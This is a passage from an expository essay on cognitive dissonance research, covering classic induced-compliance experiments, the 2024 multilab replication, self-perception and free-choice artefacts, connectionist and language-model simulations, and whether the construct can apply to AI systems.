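During the 1960s, researchers largely switched from varying how much participants were paid to varying whether they had a choice. In 1967, Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones paid students either a small or a large amount to write essays against their own views. They told some students they could refuse and simply instructed others to write. When the payment was small, the students who could refuse changed their attitudes more than those who were instructed to write. When it was large, the pattern reversed. Experiments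 of this kind became known as induced-compliance experiments, and many later ones varied only the choice. The Putin experiment follows the same design.

Choice also became a way to tell dissonance apart from competing explanations, according to Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues in *Cognitive Dissonance*. One of these was the American psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. As critics argued for such alternatives, psychologists revised Festinger's theory several times, and each revision made something different essential to dissonance. The boring-task experiment is a convenient way to compare these revisions.

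Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, argued that the conflict has to involve a person's idea of themselves. In his view, the students were troubled by the gap between "I am a decent person" and "I have just deceived someone for a dollar", rather than the gap between "the task was boring" and "I said it was fun". A student who considered himself a habitual liar should therefore have felt much less dissonance. Aronson's version later led to the induced-hypocrisy paradigm, in which people publicly recommend a good practice, such as saving water, and then recall times they failed to follow it. They tend to make up for the failure by behaving better.

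Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed a "new look" at dissonance in 1984. They argued that people feel dissonance because they believe they are responsible for bringing about something unwelcome, not because of inconsistency itself. In this case, the unwelcome result was that the woman now expected an enjoyable hour. Cooper and Stephen Worchel had found some evidence for this in 1970, when they repeated the experiment with a listener who sometimes seemed unconvinced. The students who had little reason to lie came to like the task more only if she appeared to believe them.

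Claude Steele thought that people want to see themselves as good and competent overall, and do not much mind particular inconsistencies if they can keep that view. A student who had lied could restore his self-respect by thinking about something unrelated that he valued, and then would not need to change his opinion of the pegs. In experiments Steele published with Thomas Liu in 1983, students wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who could then affirm their important values did not shift their opinion towards the essay's position. The inconsistency remained, so this result is hard to explain if only resolving it brings relief.

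Aronson's and Steele's versions sound alike but can lead to opposite predictions. For Aronson, people with high self-esteem should feel more dissonance after doing something foolish or dishonest, because it clashes with their higher opinion of themselves. For Steele, they should be less affected, because they can think of more good qualities in themselves.

Eddie Harmon-Jones and his colleagues returned to Festinger's original idea. In 1996 they had people drink an unpleasant mixture containing vinegar, write down that they liked it, and throw the paper away. Nobody had been misled, so there seems to have been no unwelcome consequence to feel responsible for. The people who had been free to refuse still reported liking the drink more than those who had not.

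Harmon-Jones also tried to explain why inconsistency is uncomfortable, which Festinger had not done. In his action-based model, cognitions help people to act, and conflicting cognitions pull towards different actions. Discomfort signals the conflict, and resolving it leaves the person ready to act without hesitating. For example, someone who has just accepted a job will do it better if they stop dwelling on the advantages of the one they turned down. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2007), in *Cognitive dissonance theory after 50 years of development*, present the model as an extension of Festinger's theory and argue that the evidence counts against the other three revisions.

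Anyone who claims that a language model has a functional version of dissonance therefore has to specify which theory they are relying on. Under Festinger's or Harmon-Jones's version, the model would need conflicting cognitions and a state that pushes it towards resolving them. Under Aronson's or Steele's, it would also need something that works as a self-concept, and under Cooper and Fazio's, something that works as a sense of responsibility. Some psychologists cite animals as evidence that the simpler versions are enough. In 2007 Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom reported that capuchin monkeys, like Brehm's participants, lost interest in options they had rejected. But the study used a free-choice design, so it has the same statistical problem as other studies of that kind.

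### Evidence that people feel dissonance

In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper indirectly tested for the feeling of dissonance. They gave students an inactive pill and told some that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and others that it would have no noticeable effect. The students then wrote an essay against their own opinion, by choice or on instruction.

Among those who had a choice, the students who expected no effect from the pill moved towards the position in the essay, as in earlier studies. Those who expected it to make them tense hardly moved. Zanna and Cooper concluded that the essay made these students tense, but that they blamed the pill and so saw no need to reconsider their opinion. The students who expected to feel relaxed changed their attitudes most, presumably because feeling tense despite a relaxing pill suggested that something was seriously wrong.

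The result is difficult to explain if people just infer their attitudes from their behaviour, because the pill did not alter what they had written. In 1981 Steele and colleagues reported a similar result with alcohol. Students who drank it after writing such an essay no longer changed their attitudes. These experiments suggest that some kind of tension contributes to the change, but the researchers inferred the tension from its supposed effects. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Cooper used skin conductance to measure students' bodily arousal, and found more arousal in those who had freely argued against their own view.

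In 1994, Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine measured dissonance by asking students how "uncomfortable", "uneasy" and "bothered" they felt. The students wrote in favour of raising tuition fees and rated these feelings either before or after reporting their attitudes. Vaidis and Bran consider the study a major advance because it found discomfort before the students changed their attitudes and less of it afterwards. Festinger's comparison of dissonance with hunger would lead one to expect this order.

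It is less clear what kind of feeling this is. Vaidis and Bran list researchers who have taken guilt, surprise or anger as signs of dissonance, while Elliot and Devine left guilt out of their measure. Festinger first wrote of discomfort and later of arousal, but a person can be excited without being uncomfortable. Researchers still have no generally accepted instrument for measuring the state.

All these studies were also small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists ten participants per condition for both Zanna and Cooper's experiment and Croyle and Cooper's. Elliot and Devine had ten per condition in one study and 24 in the other. Studies this small can reliably detect only very large effects, and they often exaggerate the effects they find.

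### The 2024 replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest study of dissonance to date, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Specialists in dissonance ran some of the laboratories. A journal approved the design and main analyses before the researchers collected any data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results.

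Vaidis and colleagues based their study on another experiment by Croyle and Cooper, from 1983, in which students argued for banning alcohol on campus. It had only 30 participants and found a very large effect. Vaidis and colleagues changed the topic to raising tuition fees, which few students support, but used a different topic at two universities where that made more sense. In nearly all the laboratories, the students had given their opinion of the proposal at least a week earlier, among questions on other topics. Many dissonance studies skip this step and compare groups only after the essay, which makes it harder to know whether anyone has changed their mind.

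In the laboratory, the students learned that a university committee was considering the increase. Two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments in favour of it. The experimenter reminded one of these groups that taking part was completely up to them and asked whether they were willing, and told the other group to begin. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies that the committee might look into. Comparing the first two groups tests the effect of choice, but the students who were told to write still argued against their own views. Only the third group provides a comparison without that inconsistency.

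The students then rated the proposal on a 9-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more support. They also rated how free they had felt to decline, from 1 to 9, and how uncomfortable and conflicted they had felt while writing, from 1 to 5.

| Group | Felt free to decline | Change in attitude | Uncomfortable | Conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For higher fees, by choice | 6.50 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
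| For higher fees, on instruction | 4.44 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, by choice | 6.91 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Choice made no detectable difference to attitudes. Students who chose to write in favor of higher fees changed their attitudes by 0.03 points more than those instructed to do so. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing such effects, and the data are hard to reconcile with an effect above about 0.11. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated the average effect in induced-compliance experiments at 0.81. The students had noticed whether they had a choice, since the two groups' ratings of their freedom differed by about two points.

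The content of the essay did make a difference. Students who freely argued for higher fees became about half a point (0.31 standard deviations) more favourable than those who wrote the neutral essay. Their full one-point change overstates the effect, because the neutral group also became about half a point more favourable without arguing for higher fees. Students who had freely argued for the increase still opposed it on average, rating the proposal 2.60 out of 9 afterwards.

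The earlier objection that researchers excluded awkward participants doesn't apply to the study by Vaidis and colleagues. Their main analyses included the students who refused to write or ignored the instructions, and they found the same pattern after leaving those students out.

**Discomfort without a link to attitude change**
The students who wrote for higher fees reported more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote the neutral essay, whether or not they had a choice. Because the study was large, this is good evidence that arguing against one's own opinion is slightly unpleasant, but it doesn't establish whether the unpleasantness causes the change in attitude.

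If discomfort explained the difference in attitude between the groups, that difference should have shrunk once the analysis accounted for discomfort. Instead it grew from 0.46 to 0.51 points, and to 0.63 when the analysis accounted for feelings of conflict. Among the students who freely argued for higher fees, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the increase.

This seems to count against Festinger's theory but does not refute it. Students who strongly oppose higher fees will probably find the essay more unpleasant and be less likely to change their minds, which could hide a real effect of discomfort. The students also rated their feelings after reporting their attitudes, so those who had changed their minds may already have felt better. Vaidis and colleagues did not plan a test of this question in advance and draw no firm conclusion.

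The study supports the claims that an inconsistency produces some discomfort and that writing an essay against one's view moves one's attitude a little towards the essay's position. It does not show that the discomfort causes the change in attitude. The groups also differed in that only the students who argued for higher fees spent several minutes thinking of reasons for them, and those reasons may have persuaded them. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. They are more confident in rejecting self-perception, because it involves no discomfort, but people could feel uncomfortable while writing and still infer their attitudes from what they wrote.

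### The dispute over choice

Defenders of the older view answered that the students who were given instructions still had some choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that these students' average rating of their own choice, 4.44, was close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If moderate freedom is enough to produce dissonance, both groups would have felt it and changed their attitudes.

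Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free the students said they felt, rather than by what the experimenters had told them. Among students who argued for higher fees, only those who reported a lot of freedom brought their attitudes into line with the essay. Pauer and colleagues concluded that the perception of choice is crucial after all, an idea that had long been part of the theory. They suggest that experimenters may no longer be able to remove this perception, since people now expect researchers to ask for their consent and are used to nominal choices such as accepting cookies on a website.

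The replicators, Sleegers and colleagues, replied in *When Replication Fails*. They agreed that their students acting on instruction had felt freer than such students had in most earlier studies, but they found nine studies in which participants acting on instruction had felt even freer. The researchers who ran those nine studies had still interpreted their results as supporting dissonance theory.

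They also pointed out that the reanalysis found only a correlation. Students with strong views on fees may feel pushed into writing the essay and also resist changing their minds, so feeling free could correlate with attitude change without causing it. Random assignment protects the original comparison from this problem, but not the reanalysis, because students were not randomly assigned to feel free. In the neutral group, students who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

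The two defences do not fit together well either. Pauer and colleagues assume in their analysis that attitudes change more as people feel freer. If perceived freedom always had this effect, the two-point difference between the groups should have produced at least some difference in attitude. The objection that both groups felt free enough is stronger if extra freedom makes no difference above some threshold. Sleegers and colleagues observe that dissonance researchers have never agreed on which view is right.

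To explain the missing effect, the Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students may have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, as Zanna and Cooper's students blamed the pill, or that a short unrelated task before the essay had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that if the students had blamed the pandemic, the effect of writing against their own opinion should have disappeared too. They also argued that if a short unrelated task could prevent dissonance, it would rarely occur in daily life, because people are nearly always in the middle of something.

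They also worried about the older evidence that these explanations were meant to defend. They collected 104 earlier induced-compliance studies that used essays and varied choice. The average study had about 17 participants per condition and the largest had 70, but a study would need 86 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. If all these small studies were sound, many more of them should have failed to find an effect, which suggests that researchers left failures unpublished. None of the 104 studies had a plan registered in advance.

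Sleegers and colleagues tested one experimental procedure and do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory. But most of the field's evidence on attitude change relies on that procedure, and Lehr and colleagues adapted it for GPT-4o. Buttlar and colleagues see more promise in methods that do not depend on giving people a choice, such as induced hypocrisy and studies of people who care about animals but eat meat. A registered replication has supported one finding from the research on meat-eating.

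## Explanations of dissonance effects that need no felt conflict

### Attitudes inferred from behaviour

In 1967 Daryl Bem offered another explanation of why Festinger and Carlsmith's students liked the dull tasks better after being paid $1 to praise them. He argued that people often infer their attitudes from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. In one of his examples, a man asked whether he likes brown bread answers that he must, because he is always eating it. Bem set out self-perception theory more fully in 1972. It applies when a person's inner cues, such as feelings, are weak or ambiguous, so that the person knows little more about the attitude than an observer would.

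An observer who knows that a student was paid $20 to praise the tasks can attribute the praise to the money. If the student was paid only $1, the observer is more likely to think he meant it. Bem thought that the students judged themselves in the same way. His theory predicts the same ratings as Festinger's without assuming any conflict or discomfort.

To support this, Bem had students listen to a recording of a man enthusiastically describing the peg-turning task. Some heard that the man had received $1 and others that he had received $20. The students in the $1 group thought he had enjoyed the task more, the same pattern as in the original participants' ratings of themselves. The listeners had no access to the man's feelings and had not lied to anyone, so they had no dissonance to reduce.

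The simulation shows that the behaviour and the payment carry enough information to produce the pattern, but not that the original participants used this information, because observers and participants could reach the same answer in different ways. Observers also do not all reason alike. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who concentrated on the person based their judgements on how much he seemed to enjoy the activity itself, while those who concentrated on the situation based them on outside rewards.

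Bem's account could apply to language models, because a model could use the essay in its context window as evidence of an attitude, just as Bem's listeners used the recording.

### The reply from arousal

Self-perception theory gives bodily arousal no role in attitude change, so its critics looked for evidence that arousal matters. In 1969 C. K. Waterman asked 77 male first-year students to write an essay and then do an easy task and a difficult one. Those who had argued against their own position did better on the easy task and worse on the difficult one than those who had argued for it, which is the effect arousal generally has on performance. Zanna and Cooper's pill experiment went further by suggesting that tension contributes to the attitude change.

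Shultz and Lepper's *Consonance Network Simulations of Arousal Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance* describes a 1978 experiment in which Cooper, Zanna and Taves manipulated arousal directly. Students took a pill that they believed was a harmless placebo. Some pills were placebos, but others contained a sedative or amphetamine. The students then wrote in favour of pardoning Richard Nixon, which nearly all of them strongly opposed. Some had a lot of choice about whether to write, and others had very little.

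With the placebo, students who had more choice moved further towards the essay's position. With the sedative, hardly anyone moved. With amphetamine, attitudes changed more than usual, even among students with little choice. These results, like those of the earlier pill experiment, are hard to explain by self-perception alone, and here the students did not know they had taken a drug.

A defender of Bem could still point out that the students who took amphetamine and had little choice reported feeling free to refuse. If the drug made them feel freer, they had more reason to treat the essay as a sign of their own opinion.

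In 1977 Fazio, Zanna and Cooper concluded that dissonance explains attitude change when people argue for a position they reject, and self-perception explains it when the position is close to their own. In their experiment, some students argued for a position more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them, and others argued for one they rejected. Some in each group could blame any tension on the small booths they sat in. Having this other explanation removed the attitude change only among students who had argued for a position they rejected.

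Under this division, self-perception explains many cases, since people hold many of their opinions only weakly. It also makes the two theories harder to test against each other. Some psychologists had already concluded that both were too flexible for any experiment to show which was right.

### Ratings that spread while preferences stay the same

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that the free-choice paradigm can produce a spreading of alternatives among people whose preferences never change. The new attitudes people report in this paradigm may therefore not reflect any effect of their behaviour. Bem and Festinger both assumed such an effect, though they disagreed about why people report new attitudes.

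Suppose a large group of people rate a lamp and a mug, and everyone gives both items 6 out of 10. These ratings contain random error, and each person really likes one item at 6.5 and the other at 5.5. When they choose between the two, 80% take the item they truly prefer. Everyone then rates the items again. Random errors cancel out over many people, so the second ratings average 6.5 for the item each person truly prefers and 5.5 for the other.

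For 80% of the people, the chosen item is now 1 point ahead. For the remaining 20%, it is 1 point behind. On average, the chosen item leads by

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

The two items started with equal ratings, so their ratings have spread by 0.6 points. A researcher who compared this spread with zero would conclude that choosing had changed people's preferences, although nobody's preferences had changed. If people had chosen by tossing a coin, the calculation would be 0.5 − 0.5, giving no spread.

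The error arises because participants' own choices, rather than random assignment, determine which item counts as chosen, and those choices reveal something about their preferences that the first rating missed. A control group that rates twice but never chooses does not solve the problem. Researchers who used such a group often excluded participants who had chosen the item they had rated lower, about a quarter on average. Those participants' first ratings were the most likely to be misleading, and the control group still contains people like them.

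Experiments that get everyone to do the same thing, such as write an assigned essay, largely avoid this problem. The problem therefore affects Brehm's experiment but not Festinger and Carlsmith's.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, showed that the artefact can closely resemble dissonance. They simulated participants with fixed preferences who rated 80 items, chose between pairs of them and rated them again. The ratings of chosen and rejected items moved further apart after difficult choices but hardly at all after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same difference, and researchers had long treated it as evidence for the theory.

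Chen and Risen also presented a proof that the artefact always produces a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that this is false in general, though true when the first ratings are equal, as in the example above. Suppose instead that people first rated their preferred item at 7 and the other at 5, when the true gap was only 1 point. If 80% again choose the item they prefer, the average change is

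0.8 × (1 − 2) + 0.2 × (−1 + 2) = −0.6

The ratings now move closer together, because the first ratings exaggerated the gap. Alós-Ferrer and Shi concluded that the paradigm is flawed but that decades of consistently positive results are still informative. This defence is limited, because in their own simulations the spread was positive when the first ratings were very close, and dissonance researchers usually choose pairs with close ratings.

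### What corrected designs found

Chen and Risen had some people choose only after they had rated or ranked everything twice. Any spread between the chosen and rejected items in this group must be an artefact, because the choice came too late to cause it. In their first study, 80 people ranked 15 art prints and chose between the prints they had placed seventh and ninth, some before the second ranking and some after it. The rankings spread even among those who had not yet chosen, and the researchers found no reliable additional effect of choosing. In a second study, they made the choice more meaningful and found an additional effect that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

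Other researchers separated people's choices from their existing preferences. In 2010 Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names would flash up too briefly to read. The screen actually showed meaningless strings of letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen. Johansson et al. (2013) used choice blindness, a technique in which experimenters secretly switch people's choices, and also found that choices can affect later preferences.

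Izuma and Murayama combined four results from corrected designs and estimated an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of uncorrected studies, had put it at 0.61. The effect therefore seems to be real, but less than half as large as psychologists had thought.

The effect of choosing on later ratings may also depend on memory. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, asked people to rate holiday destinations twice on an 8-point scale, and compared choices made before the second rating with choices made after it. During the second rating, one group saw reminders of what they had chosen. In that group, choosing added 0.64 points to the gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected destinations. In the group without reminders, it added 0.25 points, and only for choices that people could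 remember. People may remember the choices they cared about most, so memory need not be the cause, but the larger effect in the group with reminders also suggests that memory matters.

These results do not show which theory is right, because under both theories people need to know what they chose, either to infer a preference from the choice or for the choice to conflict with their other cognitions. Studies of amnesic patients seemed to show that preferences could change without memory of the choice, but they used the uncorrected design.

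### Children and capuchins

The same problem affects the 2007 study by Egan, Santos and Bloom, which tested capuchins and four-year-old children. The researchers picked three stickers or M&Ms (A, B and C) that a child or monkey seemed to like equally, and offered a choice between A and B. If the participant took A, they then offered a choice between B and C.

The children chose the previously rejected item, B, over C 37% of the time. When the experimenter had simply given them A, they chose B 53% of the time. Egan and colleagues expected 50% if the first choice had no effect, so they concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive.

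Chen and Risen argued that 50% was the wrong figure for comparison. Unless a child likes the three items exactly equally, there are six possible orders of preference. A child who prefers A to B must have one of these three:

- A, then B, then C
- A, then C, then B
- C, then A, then B

C ranks above B in two of the three, so we would expect a child whose preferences never changed to choose B only about a third of the time. Some careless choices would bring the figure closer to a half, and 37% lies between a third and a half.

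In 2010 Egan and colleagues published new experiments in which the first choice could not reveal a preference. The children chose between hidden objects, and the monkeys only appeared to choose, because the experimenter had already determined which object they would get. Izuma and Murayama accept that this removes the artefact but see problems with the later measurements. The children then made another blind choice, which could not reveal their preferences either. The monkeys made ten open choices, each of which could have changed their preference in the next. These studies leave open whether capuchins and young children change their preferences to fit their choices, and even a clear change would not show that they felt uncomfortable.

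### A network that settles its conflicts

Shultz and Lepper (1996), in *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction*, built a computer model that reproduces dissonance effects in a small artificial neural network. They call it the consonance model. It treats a person's beliefs and attitudes as a set of constraints and adjusts them until they fit together as well as possible. It works as follows:

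1. Each cognition has an activation, which is positive if the person is in favour of something and negative if the person is against it. A pair of units represents each cognition, so the network can also represent mixed feelings.
2. A link between two cognitions has a weight from −1 to +1. The weight is positive if one cognition would normally lead to the other, and negative if it would normally exclude it.
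3. Each cognition has a multiplier that determines how easily it changes. Attitudes have a multiplier of 0.5 and public actions 0.01, because a person cannot undo an action.
4. The program repeatedly selects units at random and adjusts their activations to improve the fit. It stops when the fit no longer improves.

Shultz and Lepper call the fit consonance. For each link, they multiply the weight by the activations of the two units it connects, and they add up the results over the network:

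consonance = Σ wᵢⱼ × aᵢ × aⱼ

In the Nixon experiment, a student's attitude starts at −0.5 and the essay at +0.5. When the student has a lot of choice, the link between them has a weight of 0.5. In a simplified version with one unit for each cognition, the link contributes 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.125 to consonance, so the fit is poor. Each update moves the attitude a fraction of the way towards its maximum of 1. That fraction is the attitude's multiplier (0.5) times the link's weight (0.5) times the essay's activation (0.5), or 0.125. The attitude is initially 1.5 below its maximum, so the first update raises it by about 0.19, to −0.31. After four updates it is slightly positive. The essay hardly changes, because its multiplier is 50 times smaller.

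If the student has little choice, the link's weight is only 0.1, and the attitude is still at −0.36 after four updates. To represent the drugs, Shultz and Lepper multiplied the weights and starting activations by 0.5 for the sedative and 1.5 for amphetamine. The full model reproduced the pattern Cooper and colleagues had found, including the change among students who took amphetamine and had little choice.

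The model thus provides a reply to the argument from arousal. Arousal affects the outcome in the simulation because it strengthens or weakens every influence in the network, and nobody supposes that the network feels tense. The model also reproduces effects of payment, severe initiations and free choice. Shultz and Lepper report that it sometimes fits the human data better than dissonance theory does.

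A good fit is weaker evidence when the modellers choose the settings with the result in mind. *A constraint-satisfaction model of Machiavellianism effects in cognitive dissonance* (Shultz and Lepper, 1998) reports that networks with settings for manipulative people showed the reverse of the usual effect. Manipulative people do respond this way, but the modellers could also have fitted the model to the opposite finding. Choice affects the simulated students because the modellers gave the link a higher weight when choice was high. If choice has as little effect on attitudes as the 2024 replication suggests, the model reproduces an effect that may not occur in people.

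New predictions are a better test. The model made some about choices between two undesirable items, and an experiment by Shultz and colleagues appeared to confirm them. But the experiment used the free-choice paradigm, and Izuma and Murayama list the published study among those most vulnerable to the artefact. In their simulation, where no preferences changed, choices between two unattractive items mainly raised the rating of the chosen item, while choices between two attractive ones mainly lowered the rating of the rejected item. They note that this pattern largely agrees with the results of Shultz and colleagues.

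### Rationalization as useful inference

The consonance model describes how attitudes might come to fit behaviour but does not explain why this would be useful. In 2020 the psychologist Fiery Cushman argued that rationalization can help people learn. People often act from instinct, habit or social custom rather than reasoning, and these influences can contain useful information. Someone might follow a local custom of soaking a particular bean overnight without knowing that it is poisonous when raw. If they later decide that they soak the beans because unsoaked ones are harmful, they have made up the reason, but the belief may protect them when they cook elsewhere.

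The man in Bem's example infers from his behaviour that he likes brown bread, and he is probably right. In Cushman's account, people who rationalize may be wrong about why they acted and still end up with a useful belief. This makes the changes in dissonance experiments look less irrational, but Cushman's argument is about what rationalization is for, so discomfort could still prompt it.

### Three theories written as instructions

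*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes Cushman's argument as an extension of self-perception theory. The team, led from Google DeepMind, wrote three theories as sequences of reasoning steps for simulated people. A small language model, Gemma 2, generated each person's thoughts and actions as text, and a "game master" program described what happened next.

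The Festinger actor summarises its situation, lists three attitudes and three beliefs, and looks for contradictions among them. If it finds an important one, the program records that the character feels discomfort. The model proposes three ways to resolve the conflict, selects one and adds it to the character's memory. In one run, a character called Priya had found the peg-turning boring but agreed to praise it for $5. The model resolved the conflict by having Priya think that $5 was a reasonable amount for a quick favour.

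The Aronson actor follows similar steps but looks only for conflicts that threaten the character's view of itself as moral or competent. The Bem actor's steps are to identify what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what such a person would do there. They do not include a search for conflicts. A "Minimal" actor omits all the theory-specific steps.

The researchers tested all four on versions of Brehm's experiment and the boring-task experiment, with payments of $5 and $200. They also used a 1975 study by Ronald Comer and James Laird in which people expected to have to eat a dead earthworm. After a wait, the experimenter offered them a harmless alternative, but most ate the worm anyway. The researchers ran 50 simulations per condition.

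| Result | People | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of dull task, small payment for lie | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of dull task, large payment for lie | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
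| Enjoyment of dull task, no lie | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to have to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm with a choice from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

All three theories reproduce the main patterns. Matyas and colleagues report that the Minimal actor showed no attitude change in any experiment. Its results for the dull task are less clear-cut, because it gave higher ratings after agreeing to lie than when it had not been asked to. But dissonance theory predicts higher ratings after the small payment than after the large one, and the Minimal actor did not show that effect.

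The researchers adjusted the actors and their surroundings by hand until the known effects appeared. In early runs, characters did not find the peg-turning boring because they treated it as meditation or a test of concentration, so the researchers inserted a memory that the character found the task "tedious and somewhat boring". Characters also tended to help the experimenter out of kindness, whatever the payment, so the researchers repeatedly reminded them that $5 was very little. Some characters objected to consumer products or to the ethics of making people eat worms, and the researchers added text to reassure them.

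Matyas and colleagues consider this tuning useful because it reveals assumptions the original theories left unstated. For example, a student in the 1950s may have taken for granted that a dull task is simply dull. But the tuning also means the final match is not an independent test of the theories. The instructions for the Festinger actor include the claim that people usually rationalize what they have done rather than reverse it, which is close to the result the simulation was meant to produce.

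The Minimal actor's results suggest that Gemma 2 did not produce the full patterns without the added steps. This is weak evidence about other models. Lehr and colleagues, for instance, gave GPT-4o no such steps and still reported a change in its ratings.

### Why a sufficient mechanism may not be the real one

Matyas and colleagues say their simulations demonstrate "mechanistic sufficiency", meaning that each set of steps is enough to generate the pattern. The consonance model and Bem's results with listeners support similar claims. Together, these results show that a person, a small network or a language model can produce the ratings we expect from dissonance without feeling any conflict.

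The Festinger and Bem actors follow different steps but give similar ratings, so we cannot tell from the ratings which steps a person followed. To find out, researchers have to interfere with a step that only one theory requires, or measure it separately. For example, removing the search for contradictions should stop the Festinger actor from changing its attitudes, but the Bem actor has no such search. Matyas and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to remove individual steps systematically and test different wordings.

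Psychologists cannot delete a step from a person's reasoning, but they can change how people interpret their tension, as Fazio, Zanna and Cooper did, or ask them how they feel. The students in the 2024 replication reported more discomfort when they argued against their own views. A simulation without feelings shows that their attitudes could have changed in the same way without this discomfort, but not that the discomfort had no effect.

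## Can a psychological term be used without implying an inner state?

One response to simulations of dissonance is that "dissonance" is simply the wrong word for what happens in them. A functionalist could defend the word with a short argument:

1. A construct's causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it does, determines what counts as an instance of it.
2. A learned system, such as a language model, can contain a process with that role.
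3. The term can therefore apply to the system whether or not the system feels anything.

The argument concerns the functional reading. It is unnecessary for the behavioural reading and cannot establish the experiential one. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but they are harder to defend for dissonance and projection than for a construct such as memory, because Festinger's definition of dissonance includes discomfort and Freud's concept of projection includes denial.

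### Labels and hidden causes

The first premise assumes that every construct has causes and effects, but MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) pointed out that some do not. They proposed the term *intervening variable* for a concept that only summarises data, and *hypothetical construct* for one that refers to an unobserved thing or process.

MacCorquodale and Meehl compare two kinds of statement about electricity. If 10 volts produce a current of 2 amperes in a wire, its resistance is 5 ohms, which describes only the relation between voltage and current in that wire. A statement about electrons is supported by experiments, but it also includes the claim that certain particles exist. They call this extra content "surplus meaning", a phrase from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

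Surplus meaning makes a claim easier to refute. The psychologist Clark Hull calculated an animal's "habit strength" from the number, size and delay of its rewards and the timing of the signal to respond. If animals respond as his formula predicts, habit strength exists in the trivial sense that the formula is right, and the only question left is whether the name is convenient. But if "habit strength" also means a change in the nervous system, the theory could be false even if the formula fits perfectly.

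"Dissonance" can be used in either way. It can simply name the extra attitude change among people who chose to write an essay, compared with people who were told to write one. In that sense, dissonance in the 2024 replication was 0.03 points on a 9-point scale. It makes no sense to ask whether dissonance caused the extra change, because it is the extra change. A chatbot could have dissonance in this sense as easily as a student could, but the first premise does not apply, since a difference between two averages has no causal role inside anyone.

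Festinger's own concept is a hypothetical construct, a state that comes after the conflict and drives the change in attitude. The first premise can apply to this concept, but the ratings are then no longer enough to show that the state exists. The same distinction applies to projection, where the false consensus effect is close to an intervening variable and defensive projection is a hypothetical construct.

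MacCorquodale and Meehl were particularly worried about researchers who move from one kind of concept to the other without noticing. A psychoanalyst may introduce "libido" as a general term for sexual needs, but later describe it as flowing, being dammed up and returning to earlier channels. The analyst then uses these properties as explanations, even though the nervous system has no pipes for libido to flow through. A researcher could make the same mistake with a chatbot by defining dissonance as a change in its ratings and then saying that dissonance caused the change.

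They wanted psychologists to keep using hypothetical constructs, but asked that these be compatible with neurophysiology, the science one level more basic than psychology. They also accepted that the imagery need not be literally true. If some neural process had the formal properties of dammed-up libido, it would not matter that the process involved no liquid.

That concession helps the argument for transfer because it treats a construct's structure as more important than its material. It also suggests looking for evidence at the next level down, which in a language model is its activations. Researchers with access to the model can record all of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

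### Which parts belong to the definition

Defining dissonance by its causal role requires deciding how much of the theory that role includes. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. For dissonance, this network connects arguing against one's own view with discomfort, attitude change, and the effects of sedatives and misleadingly described pills. A study that finds only a shift in a chatbot's ratings has reproduced one of these links.

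People who attach different meanings to a term can also disagree about the same result. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test measures repressed hostility may convince the first psychologist that it does not measure aggressiveness. Readers could likewise disagree about a study of "projection" in language models if some think of Freud's defense mechanism and others of the sandwich-board study, in which students tended to expect others to make the same choice they had.

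However, a construct does not have to keep every link. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and the gas in a flask, though they measure the two in different ways, because one theory covers both. Some links also turn out to be wrong. If students' attitudes do not respond to having a choice, as the 2024 replication suggests, it would be odd to require that a chatbot's attitudes do.

Cronbach and Meehl's history of temperature might even be a reason to drop discomfort from the definition of cognitive dissonance. The concept of temperature began with the observation that some objects feel hotter than others. Scientists found that a column of mercury gave more regular results than touch, and later explained those results by the motion of particles. Touch had been the original criterion, but it turned out to be a rather poor measure. Psychologists may eventually treat discomfort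 the same way, as an unreliable sign of a process they can define without it.

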